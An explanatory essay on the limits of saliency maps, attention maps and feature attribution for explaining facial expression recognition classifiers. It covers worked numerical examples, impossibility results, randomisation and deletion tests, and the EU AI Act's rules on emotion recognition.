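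These samples can't show how common heatmaps are in FER as a whole, because the reviewers looked for papers about explanation. Most FER papers may not explain their classifiers at all. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) selected studies by subject, and only six of its 31 studies used any explanation technique. Three of the six drew pictures of importance, and the other three plotted how the network's internal values for different expressions cluster. On the other hand, Johnson and colleagues excluded papers that mention interpretability only briefly, so they would miss many papers that add a heatmap as a last figure.

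### Why this format

The clearest cause is that the inputs to classifiers changed. Early FER systems computed hand-designed features, such as local texture patterns or distances between landmarks, and passed them to a fairly simple classifier. An explanation could name those features. A network that learns directly from pixels has no named features, and its inputs can be matched to human descriptions of a face only by their position.

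The 29 papers fit this account well. All three transparent models used action units as inputs, and their explanations were weights or rules for those units. Every post-hoc paper that worked with raw images used feature attribution. The change of input is well documented, but the claim that it caused the change of explanation is an inference from this pattern.

Convenience is better documented, though mostly outside affective computing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common kind, used by 24 of them. When asked why they had chosen their method, 18 cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research backing. Eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample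 is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

FER researchers give similar reasons. Gaya-Morey and colleagues replaced LIME with gradient maps mainly to save computation. The review of FER for the elderly describes a software module for social robots that offers LIME, SHAP and RISE, which hides random parts of the image. All three work with any classifier, so the module's developers could swap the network without changing the explanation software.

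Widely used methods also attract more users because they are easier to justify to reviewers and there are more examples to copy. But researchers who develop new explanation methods have partly shifted to other approaches. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Feature attribution and saliency maps accounted for 18% of them, compared with 31% for concept-based explanations. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. These figures don't contradict the survey of practitioners, because most of the conference papers propose new methods, whereas a typical FER paper applies an existing one.

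Heatmaps probably also caught on because they were laid over faces. A viewer needs no training to see that a red patch lies on a mouth, and everyone has ideas about what mouths do in a smile. Johnson and colleagues note that people find saliency maps of images easier to interpret than maps of sound, which require expertise. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of how systems present explanations to people, found that heatmaps were the most frequent visualisation and suggests that the likely reason is that they convey patterns quickly.

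Heatmaps are also easy to include in a paper. A single figure with one row of faces and one column per emotion illustrates the whole system, and making it requires no participants. This convenience may explain why so many papers evaluate only a few examples, but this is a guess, because no one has surveyed FER researchers about whether it influenced them.

### What regulators and funders ask for

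Researchers in affective computing often cite the law as a reason to explain their models. In *Assessing Mental Health with AI*, an interview published by TRR 318, a German research centre on explanation, David Johnson says that the EU's AI Act imposes strict transparency and interpretability requirements on emotion recognition systems. The Act treats these systems in three ways, only one of which could create a demand for explanations of individual labels.

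According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions took effect in February 2025. Providing a heatmap does not exempt a system from the ban.

The Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition elsewhere to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. National Law Review reports that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The duty doesn't cover the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's guidance, let alone the reasons for a label. A notice at a shop entrance could be enough.

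The Act classes the permitted uses as high-risk, so they will have to meet the stricter transparency requirements that Johnson has in mind. These requirements do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, extended the deadlines. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems. The Act will not require heatmaps or any other particular form of explanation.

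The Act probably did not make heatmaps the usual explanation, because they were already common when it entered into force in August 2024. A draft had been public since 2021, however, and may have encouraged some researchers. Only three of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named regulatory compliance as a goal, while 20 wanted to increase trust. The Act is better evidence of why researchers say explanation matters than of why they choose heatmaps.

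There is even less evidence about funders. The German Research Foundation paid for the 2023 review by Johnson and colleagues through TRR 318, so at least one large funder supports work on explanation. But that review criticized the field's reliance on saliency maps.

### How papers argue from a map

Khaireddin and Chen's use of heatmaps in *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) is typical. They trained a convolutional network on FER2013, a collection of nearly 36,000 small images of faces, and spent most of their effort finding the best training settings. The network reached an accuracy of 73.28%, compared with an estimated 65.5% for people. At the end of the paper, they printed a saliency map of one face for each of the seven labels to show how the network makes its decisions.

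They judged from these seven pictures that the network captures most of the critical regions for each emotion. Their clearest example is a map that covers almost all of a woman's face. Such a map suggests that the network responds to the face, but it does not show how the network tells her expression from the other six, because a map that covered every face completely would look equally good for anger and for happiness.

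Several maps also highlighted parts of the background, which Khaireddin and Chen call "clear mistakes in the saliency maps". The mistake could be in the network, if it did use the background, or in the maps. If the maps are wrong about the background, they may be wrong about the faces too, and the dark backgrounds in the other pictures no longer show that the network ignores them. The researchers treated the bright faces as evidence about the network without settling which was at fault. They suggested that a network that ignored useless regions would be more accurate, which they could have begun to test by blanking out the backgrounds and measuring the accuracy again.

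There is a technical difficulty as well. Khaireddin and Chen describe their maps as gradients of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and not of the class score. For a label c with probability p_c, the loss is −log p_c, and its gradient with respect to a pixel x is

∂L/∂x = Σₖ pₖ ∂Sₖ/∂x − ∂S_c/∂x

where the sum runs over all seven labels. As with maps of the probability, a pixel can therefore be bright mainly because it affects the score of a competing label.

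In *Kids’ Emotion Recognition Using Various Deep-Learning Models with Explainable AI* (2022), Rathod, Dalvi and colleagues chose their method by how the heatmaps looked. They wanted to help teachers of online classes follow their pupils' moods. They trained seven networks on videos of children, including their own recordings of twelve children aged 7 to 10, and the most accurate network reached about 91%. The heatmaps were meant to win the teachers' trust by showing why the system had chosen a label.

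Rathod and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with two related methods. Grad-CAM++ averages the gradients with different weights so it can locate several instances of the same thing in one image. They call the other method SoftGrad, ScoreGrad and ScoreCam in different places, but their description matches Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much it raises the network's confidence in the label. They preferred this method because it gave "clearer visualizations", and called Grad-CAM the least clear.

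It is reasonable to want a clear picture for teachers, but clarity is a matter of plausibility, and a blurred map may be more faithful if the network uses a wide area of the face. Score-CAM might well have won a test of faithfulness too, since it directly measures changes in the network's output, but Rathod and colleagues report no such test. Johnson and colleagues, who include this study among their 29, describe its evaluation as a qualitative review of a few explanations.

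The colour scale in these maps can also mislead, because yellow marks the largest contribution and red the smallest. A teacher used to red as the "hot" colour would read the maps backwards.

Rathod and colleagues also write that users who see which features contribute to an emotion can understand the reason for it. This is a claim about the child, not the network, and no heatmap can show what the child feels. The EU bans emotion recognition in education, so a school there could no longer use such a system.

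The same kind of argument still appears in new work. Videla and Mukamalla (2026), in *Explainable gradient convolutional vector fuzzy pattern analysis based on ensemble model*, combine several classifiers and use Grad-CAM heatmaps to show which facial regions contributed. They state that the heatmaps make the model more transparent by letting users understand how it identifies expressions. Their reported results are an accuracy of 97% and similar measures of how often the system's labels are correct, all of which would be the same if the heatmaps were random.

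### Attention maps

Attention maps look like saliency maps, but they show weights that the network already computes when it classifies a face. A transformer divides the face into patches and combines information from them in each attention layer. The layer scores how well each patch matches the current query, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one. Its output is Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of patch i and vᵢ is a list of numbers that carries information from that patch. An attention map colours each patch by its weight. This takes almost no extra computation, and Johnson and colleagues count attention-based models as interpretable by design.

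The main objection to treating attention weights as an explanation is that they don't measure how much each part of the face contributed to the score. Suppose a layer gives a weight of 0.6 to the mouth, 0.3 to the brow and 0.1 to the cheek, and that at a weight of one these patches would add 1, 4 and 0 points to the score for "happy". Their actual contributions are then 0.6, 1.2 and 0 points. The attention map shows the mouth twice as bright as the brow, although the brow contributed twice as much.

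In a full network, each patch already contains information from the others after the first layer, so a mouth patch that is bright in a late layer's attention map may carry information about the eyes. A standard transformer classifier also computes its attention weights before any class scores, so the attention map is the same for "happy" and "surprise", whereas a gradient map would differ.

Fan and colleagues, whose work the review of FER for the elderly describes, used both kinds of map to compare three networks. They applied Grad-CAM to a convolutional network and added up the attention weights over all layers for two transformers, one of which they designed. The convolutional network's maps covered large areas of the face, the standard transformer's maps sometimes highlighted the edge of the picture, and their own transformer's maps picked out more specific features. Comparing the two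 transformers is fairer because their maps were made the same way. The convolutional network's maps may differ partly because Grad-CAM's coarse grid produces large blobs whatever the network does.

### Speech and combined signals

In research on speech, attribution has the same role but produces less readable pictures. Researchers commonly turn the sound into a spectrogram, an image that plots frequency against time, and draw a heatmap on it. *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, lists reusing general explanation methods on audio models as one of two main approaches, and argues that explanations people can listen to are more intuitive when pictures take expertise to read. A bright patch at 300 hertz means little to most people, so they are less likely to make up a reason for it than for a bright patch over a mouth. This makes the heatmap less useful but perhaps also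 less misleading.

Only one of the 29 papers in the 2023 review used sound alone. Eight combined several signals, usually the face, the voice and the words. A typical explanation for these combined systems shows how much each signal counted, as attention weights or a bar chart of SHAP values. Johnson and colleagues criticise most of this work for looking for the dominant signal and neglecting how the signals interact. If someone says "great" in a flat voice, the sarcasm lies in the mismatch between word and tone, which two separate bars cannot show. One of the few exceptions is M²Lens, an interactive tool that shows whether the signals complement, dominate or contradict one another. Its developers evaluated it in case studies with three experts.

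Bar charts also depend on how one combines the attributions. Suppose the voice has 100 features with an average absolute SHAP value of 0.01, and the face has 10 with an average of 0.05. The face matters five times as much by the average, but the voice matters twice as much by the sum (1.0 against 0.5).

The choice between averaging and summing attributions affects performance in *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026), which uses attributions to decide how much each of several models should count towards a joint prediction. On MELD, a benchmark for recognising emotions in conversations, weighting by the average gave an F1-score of about 0.567, while weighting by the sum gave 0.596. Averaging had suppressed the models with many features. The better version only matched a simple system that feeds all signals into one classifier, which scored 0.5955.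 But unlike most papers with heatmaps, the experiment uses attributions in a way that lets a poor choice lower a measurable result.

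## What a highlighted region does not tell you

If the software calculated the map of the party photograph correctly and the woman's mouth is bright, the viewer knows that her mouth contributed to the score and how much. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, points out that saliency maps can only show where a model attends, not what it does with the information there, so a map of a face leaves out most of what a viewer would want to know.

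### Which property of the region counted

*Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) compares heatmaps of the same people photographed happy and unhappy. In the heatmap of one woman's happy face, the mouth was bright, and the researchers concluded that the smile and the teeth were important. Her teeth also showed in the unhappy picture, where the map gave them less relevance. Comparing two pictures of one person is better than interpreting a single map because it holds identity constant. But the shape of her lips differed between the pictures. The network may have responded to the curve of the lips, the bright strip of teeth between them, or both, and the mouth would be bright in the heatmap in each case.

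Other fields have the same difficulty. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for bird species usually mark the head or upper body whatever the species, so they don't show whether colour, texture or shape decided the label. *Signal or noise?* notes that a highlighted T-wave in a heart recording could indicate the wave's height, its shape or the length of an interval that ends with it.

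Viewers tend to assume that the network detected whatever they see in the bright region, but it may have detected something else. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) gives the example of an image of an astronaut on the moon that a network labelled "shovel". The paper's method, which looks for recurring patterns inside the network, suggested that the network had detected dirt and the kind of ski pants people wear to clear snow. Someone looking at a bright patch on the astronaut's legs would see part of a spacesuit.

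Teeth are a useful test case because they are easy to see but are not themselves an expression. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet pictures, 500 for each of seven labels. Teeth showed in 378 of the happy faces and 112 of the neutral ones. Across the whole set, 22% of the faces with visible teeth were labelled happy, compared with 7% of the others, so detecting teeth would help a network trained on similar pictures predict the labels.

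A transformer trained for FER seemed to depend somewhat on visible teeth. Its recall, the share of faces with a given label that it identified correctly, averaged 0.46 across labels when teeth were visible and 0.39 when they were not. But the two figures come from different sets of faces, and people who show their teeth may be making stronger expressions.

Tsangko and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to report both the emotion and whether teeth were visible. When it reported teeth that were not visible, it usually labelled the face happy, and it did so for every such face whose correct label was surprise. They infer that the model treats teeth as evidence of a smile, and the smile as evidence of happiness. But it could also have classified the face as happy first and then reported teeth to match. A heatmap that highlights the mouth would be consistent with both explanations.

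Shape and texture are also hard to separate on a map, because they occupy the same pixels. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes tests with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. Without shading to show depth, five leading networks chose the object that matched the shape in 35% of trials and the one that matched the texture in 27%. A map that highlights the whole object is consistent with either choice. On a mouth, the shape would be the outline of the lips, and the texture might be lipstick or stubble.

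### How the regions worked together

With the brow left out, the invented surprise score is the product 4em, where e is eye widening and m is mouth opening. Suppose a second model, also without the brow, uses the sum 2e + m. For a face with e = 0.5 and m = 1, both models give a score of 2. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign 1 point to the eyes and 1 to the mouth in each model, so the two models have identical maps.

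Given an image of someone yawning with closed eyes (e = 0, m = 1), the product model outputs 0 because it requires both movements, while the sum model outputs 1, half its score for the surprised face. Someone who had seen only the maps of the surprised face could not have predicted this difference, although both maps were correct.

A saliency map can also highlight a region because the model uses it to correct for noise in another region. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call such a feature a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the label but helps the model remove noise from a feature that does. They mention lighting as a possible suppressor in images.

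Here is their simplest example in terms of a face. Suppose the mouth measurement x₁ equals the strength of the smile y minus the amount of shadow on the face x₂, and the forehead shows the shadow alone. The best model adds the two:

S = x₁ + x₂ = (y − x₂) + x₂ = y

For a full smile (y = 1) with a shadow of 0.4, the mouth measurement is 0.6. With a baseline of zero, the map assigns 0.6 to the mouth and 0.4 to the forehead. The map is correct, and occlusion would confirm it, since removing the forehead value alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. But the forehead has nothing to do with smiling, so a viewer who saw it highlighted might wrongly conclude that the network detects raised brows or is broken.

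Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP and plain gradients among the methods that assign importance to suppressors, and they regard this as a failure of the methods. One could reply that the model does use the forehead, so a faithful map should include it. In that case, the error is in concluding that a region is a sign of happiness because the model uses it, as many viewers will.

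Some properties, such as symmetry, involve more than one region. *Facing Asymmetry* (Büchner, Penzel and colleagues, 2024) studied whether expression classifiers depend on the symmetry of the face. A network might respond to how well the two corners of the mouth match. A saliency map could then highlight both corners, but it would look the same if the network had examined each corner separately.

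Correlated regions also make it harder to tell which part of the face matters for a label in general. In many smiles the cheeks and the lip corners move together, so one network may learn to rely mainly on the cheeks and another, equally accurate, on the mouth. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a short, computer-checked proof that in such a case no ranking of features can match each model, stay the same across equally good models and order every pair of features, all at once. A ranking that matches each of these two networks puts the cheeks first for one and the mouth first for the other, so it does not stay the same.

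*Signal or noise?* compared models trained on the same heart recordings for the same task, but from different random starting points. The models all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. A map of an expression classifier may therefore be a poor guide to the same classifier after retraining.

### What would change the label

A map usually explains one class score, but the label depends on which score is highest. In the party photograph, happiness scored 4 and surprise scored 2. Suppose the woman's open mouth contributes 2 points to each. The mouth is bright in the map for happiness, but closing it would lower the scores to 2 and 0, so the label would still be "happy".

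Suppose also that her narrowed eyes lower the surprise score by 3 points but have no effect on the happiness score, so they are dark in the map for happiness. Widening them would raise surprise to 5 and change the label. The choice between the two labels therefore depends on the dark region rather than the bright one.

One remedy is to explain the difference between the two scores instead of a single score. The mouth then gets 0 and the eyes get 3. This requires choosing the competing label in advance, and it still doesn't show how far the eyes would have to open to change the label. Counterfactual explanations address this directly by presenting a changed input that gets a different label.

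### Which way the score would move

A signed map shows whether a region raised or lowered the score compared with the baseline. It is tempting to conclude that more of the same would raise the score further. Two invented scores for mouth opening m, both with a baseline of 0, show why this doesn't follow. The first rises steadily:

S₁ = m

The second rises to a peak and then falls, as it might in a network that takes a half-open mouth for surprise and a gaping one for a yawn:

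S₂ = 4m up to m = 0.5, and 3 − 2m after that

At m = 1, both scores are 1, a rise of 1 from the baseline. The mouth is the only input, so a method that accounts for the whole rise must give it an attribution of 1 in both cases. If the mouth opens a little further, to 1.1, the first score rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.8.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general result. It concerns methods with two properties, which Integrated Gradients and SHAP both have:

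- Completeness, as described for Integrated Gradients, means that the attributions add up to the score's change from the baseline. If the baseline is a collection of inputs, their average score serves as the starting point.
- Linearity means that attributions add up in the same way as scores. If a score is a sum of separate terms, such as one for the brow and one for the mouth, each feature gets the attribution that its own term would give it.

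The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes scores that bend, like the second score above, and that the baseline lies outside the small range the user is asking about. Neural networks easily meet the first condition. To see why the second matters, suppose a user asks what happens between m = 0.9 and m = 1.1. With a baseline of 0, the score can rise or fall substantially before that range begins, so the total rise doesn't limit the slope inside it.

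Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing. Suppose that for an attribution of 1, a rule gives the answer "yes, opening the mouth further raises the score" with probability p. Both scores have this attribution, so the rule is right about the first with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any rule, so at least one of them is no higher than the 1/2 that a coin toss would achieve.

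In the theorem, these probabilities become sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" over all models in the class for which the answer is yes, and specificity is the same for "no". Their sum can't exceed 1, the same sum a coin flip gives. Adding more features doesn't help, because for any set of attributions one can build one version of the mouth's term that rises and another that falls.

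"No better than random guessing" therefore describes a worst case over a rich class of models. It means that the attribution alone can't justify the conclusion, so anyone confident of it must be relying on other knowledge about the network. It does not mean that a typical map is wrong half the time or that its numbers are random.

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested the methods on eight datasets, using practical tasks such as finding out whether changing a feature would improve the output and whether a model depends on a feature it should ignore. Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing on trained networks, so the failure extends beyond specially constructed functions.

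### Limits of the theorem

The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete. At m = 1, the gradient of the first score is 1 and that of the second is −2, so the gradient correctly distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can answer questions about very small changes. But expressions rarely change by so little, and the gradient at one point does not show where the score's slope will change.

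How far a gradient can be trusted depends on how sharply the score can curve. If the gradient is g and the second derivative never exceeds K in size, then a change of d in the input changes the score by

gd, give or take Kd²/2

With g = 1 and K = 4, opening the mouth by 0.1 raises the score by between 0.08 and 0.12. Opening it by 1 could change the score by anywhere from −1 to 3. Without a known limit K, we can't guarantee how much a step of any fixed size will change the score.

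Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the functions a model could be, given its prediction for one input, and keep only those that would produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the function's slopes and curvature are known to be low, and SHAP becomes informative when the tree is known to be shallow.

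Günther and colleagues' analysis covers tabular data, not images, and "any differentiable function" is a much larger class than the networks that training tends to produce. But it suggests that a developer would have to supply more than a map. They propose adding either a statement about how simple or robust the model is, or an explanation that the developer attests is valid for a whole neighbourhood of the input.

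This problem doesn't arise in linear models, because their output can't rise and then fall as an input increases. In the happiness formula from earlier, a full-strength smile with a baseline of zero gets attributions of 0.8 and 0.5, which are the weights and also the slopes everywhere. The same isn't true of a nonlinear network that takes in pixels.

The most serious objection is that a trained network isn't designed to make saliency maps misleading. Training may favour scores that rise fairly steadily as an expression gets stronger, in which case a bright, positive region would usually mean that strengthening the expression there would raise the score. The experiments on eight datasets count against relying on this, but they can't settle whether it holds for a particular expression classifier, which anyone with access to the classifier can check.

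### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model repeatedly on inputs suited to it. In the example, a single run at m = 1.1 is enough to tell the two scores apart. To answer a question about a range of changes, one can sample many altered inputs and count how often the score rises. They found that this simple approach can outperform elaborate attribution methods.

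The approach can require a lot of computation. Their version evaluates the model about 20,000 times, as many as 32 of the occlusion maps described earlier would require. Many questions need far fewer evaluations. Testing 100 independent changes is enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what proportion of changes raise the score. Testing 20,000 reduces the margin of error to less than one point.

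Faces are harder to test in practice because the changes must be to the expression, not to random pixels. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) used a text-controlled image editor to alter one property step by step, and recorded the classifier's output at each step. They trained three networks to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary pictures, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs.

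LIME maps highlighted the fur for the two biased networks, but these maps were not clearly different from the unbiased network's. Darkening a dog's fur changed the answer of both biased networks, while the unbiased one still answered "dog". This showed that the biased networks used the darkness of the fur, whereas the maps had shown only where the fur was.

Even so, the result depends on looking at the whole curve. Penzel and Denzler summarise each curve by the average size of the change per step. For fur colour this was 0.0099 in the unbiased network and about 0.011 in the biased ones, so the average barely distinguishes them. It also ignores the direction of change. In their example, a young person's hair turns from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might guess older at first and then younger again, since some young people bleach their hair.

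Büchner and colleagues applied direct querying to expression classifiers. Models trained on FER2013 had averaged 97% accuracy on healthy volunteers but 58% on patients with paralysis on one side of the face. But the researchers had recorded the two groups with different cameras, so symmetry was not the only possible cause of the gap. They therefore generated 200 synthetic faces, kept each face's identity, lighting and pose fixed, and reduced the movement of its left side in ten steps.

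All 17 classifiers gave lower average scores for all six emotions as symmetry fell, but the size of the effect varied widely. Each step towards symmetry raised one classifier's output for surprise by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and another's output for fear by only 0.02 points.

This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap could provide, but it does not quite isolate symmetry. A face whose left half stays still is also less expressive, because it moves less in total. Reducing the movement equally on both sides, by the same total amount as freezing one half, would show how much of the effect comes from expressiveness. The faces were also synthetic, and the classifiers might respond differently to photographs.

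The same approach can separate shape from texture, which overlap completely on a saliency map. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this for identity rather than emotion in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*. They generated faces whose three-dimensional shape and surface colouring could be varied independently, and asked 14 people to rate how much random faces resembled four colleagues. The shape settings predicted the ratings, but the texture settings did not. Networks whose internal values captured the same shape information predicted the ratings better.

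Unlike reading a map, querying requires the researcher to think of a property before testing it, a limitation Penzel and Denzler acknowledge. A researcher would be unlikely to darken the fur or freeze half the face without some reason to suspect that it mattered.

### What a correct map does establish

If a network's score does not depend on a pixel, Integrated Gradients gives that pixel a value of zero. In a correct map, a non-zero value on the wall behind a woman at a party therefore proves that the score depends on that part of the picture, at least somewhere between the black baseline and the photograph. This holds however complicated the network is, but not for every method. SHAP's original definition fills in missing features based on those present, so it can assign importance to a cheek that the model ignores if the cheek helps to predict the mouth, which the model uses.

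Even with Integrated Gradients, a region that is dark on the map can still affect the score. At m = 1.5, the second mouth score is 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, the same as at the baseline. The mouth therefore gets an attribution of zero and would be dark on the map, although it is the only thing the model uses and opening it further would lower the score.

If a correct map highlights the mouth of the woman at the party, it supports the first of the three claims, that her mouth affected the score for "happy" in this photograph. Researchers can edit the photograph to test whether her lips, teeth or lipstick made the difference.

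## Testing whether a map depends on the model

The examples so far assumed that the map was correct. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so researchers have to test a map indirectly, which they can do without asking people whether it looks right. They can alter the network and see whether the map changes, or alter the photograph where the map is bright and see whether the score changes.

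### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that alter the network. The model randomisation test destroys what the network has learned, layer by layer:

1. Compute a map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the class scores with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until all the weights are random.
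4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The test scrambles a trained network in stages until it can no longer recognise anything. If the map has hardly changed by then, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 17 stages on a copy of Inception v3 that had learned to classify everyday photographs. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. Manresa-Yee and colleagues' face classifier uses the Inception v3 design.

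The data randomisation test trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so the network can only memorise them. In the experiments, it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. An expression classifier trained this way would not have learned to connect smiles with the label "happy". If its maps for "happy" looked the same as a normal classifier's, a bright mouth on the normal classifier's map would not be evidence that it had learned that connection.

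Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, which produces sharper and more attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Neither map changed noticeably when the researchers scrambled the weights. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still had positive values over most of the digit.

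Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In its maps of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of scrambling the model. The researchers also compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The maps remained similar by this measure when the researchers ignored the plus and minus signs of the maps' values, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

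Gradient times input behaved the same way, and a small example shows why. Take four pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. If the trained network's gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the attributions are 0.1, −0.2, 0.8 and −0.9. If scrambling changes the gradients to 1, 1, −1 and −1, the attributions become 0.1, 0.2, −0.8 and −0.9. The rank correlation between the two maps is only 0.2 when signs are kept, but the maps are identical when signs are dropped, because both then reproduce the brightness of the photograph.

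An unsigned Integrated Gradients map of an expression classifier with scrambled weights would probably still look like a face. With a black baseline, the bright teeth in a smile would tend to stand out even if the network had learned nothing about smiles.

### The comparison with edge detectors

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. Johnson and colleagues cite the paper as showing that many saliency methods perform like edge detectors that depend on neither the model nor the data.

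A saliency map can resemble an edge detector's output and still depend on the network, since networks use edges, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the map ignores the model. The randomisation tests measure dependence, and gradients and Grad-CAM passed them. The maps most similar to the edge detector's output came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which failed. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards stricter evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods. Saliency maps in general did not pass, however, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as passing fully.

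Edges can appear even in the gradient map of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one convolution, followed by a ReLU and a sum. For fixed weights, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. On an evenly lit cheek, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. At the border of the lips, some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes and the outline of the lips appears in the map.

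Edges are especially misleading on faces because many of the strongest ones lie around the eyes, brows and mouth, so an edge detector would highlight the regions that people expect an emotion classifier to use.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the results depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Correct maps for the random and trained networks could therefore look much alike, and the similarity would come from the pictures rather than a fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ordinary photographs with one centred object.

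To test this, they designed tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the image. In one, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group, here the espresso. The network named the correct object about 77% of the time. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test using digits with added shapes, where one network had learned to name the shape and another the digit.

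These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned, but not that it does so on face crops. Face crops are more like the original digits than like the paired photographs, because each contains one large, centred object. An equivalent test for FER could place two faces side by side and train the network to label only the one on the left. A good map should leave the face on the right dark.

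Adebayo and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They noted that untrained networks already process images in useful ways, and that a map which ignores the weights might still carry information about the network's architecture. They considered such a map suitable only for questions that can be answered from the architecture alone. They also cited a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image under certain conditions.

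Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map for debugging a model has to depend on that model, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass, because its dots would change whenever the weights did.

The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four methods to three networks that locate and label objects, and scored by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on one network, 5 on another and 1 on the third. It did best on the network that has no ReLUs, where it is the same as a plain gradient. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 detections per combination, but they are a good reason to repeat the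 test on the expression classifier one wants to explain.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion tests alter the photograph rather than the network. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the usual version, which comes from the paper that introduced RISE. The software removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the label's probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The test's score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better.

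Suppose the network gives the party photograph a probability of 0.81 for "happy", and we divide the face into three equal parts. One map ranks the mouth first, the eyes and cheeks second and the forehead last. As we delete the parts in that order, the probability falls to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

[(0.81 + 0.40)/2 + (0.40 + 0.20)/2 + (0.20 + 0.15)/2] / 3 = 0.36

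A second map ranks the parts in the opposite order, and the probabilities are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.15. The area is then about 0.63, so the first map does better.

Insertion reverses this by starting with an empty or heavily blurred image and restoring the most important pixels first. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. A real test uses many small steps. *Poly-CAM* (2022), for example, removes or restores 224 pixels at a time in 224 steps, which covers every pixel of a 224-by-224 image.

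Both tests use only how a map ranks the pixels, so they can't check whether one region should be twice as bright as another. They can also miss mistakes in the ranking. The invented surprise score 4em − b starts at 1 for the example face. It falls to −1 when we delete either the eyes or the mouth, and stays there when we delete the other. A map that ranks the eyes above the mouth therefore gets the same result as one that ranks the mouth above the eyes.

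### A grey patch over the mouth

Deleting a mouth from an image means replacing it with something else, such as a grey patch. As with occlusion maps, the probability of "happy" may then fall because the smile is gone or because the network never saw a face with a grey patch in training. Wang and colleagues note that the two causes are difficult to separate.

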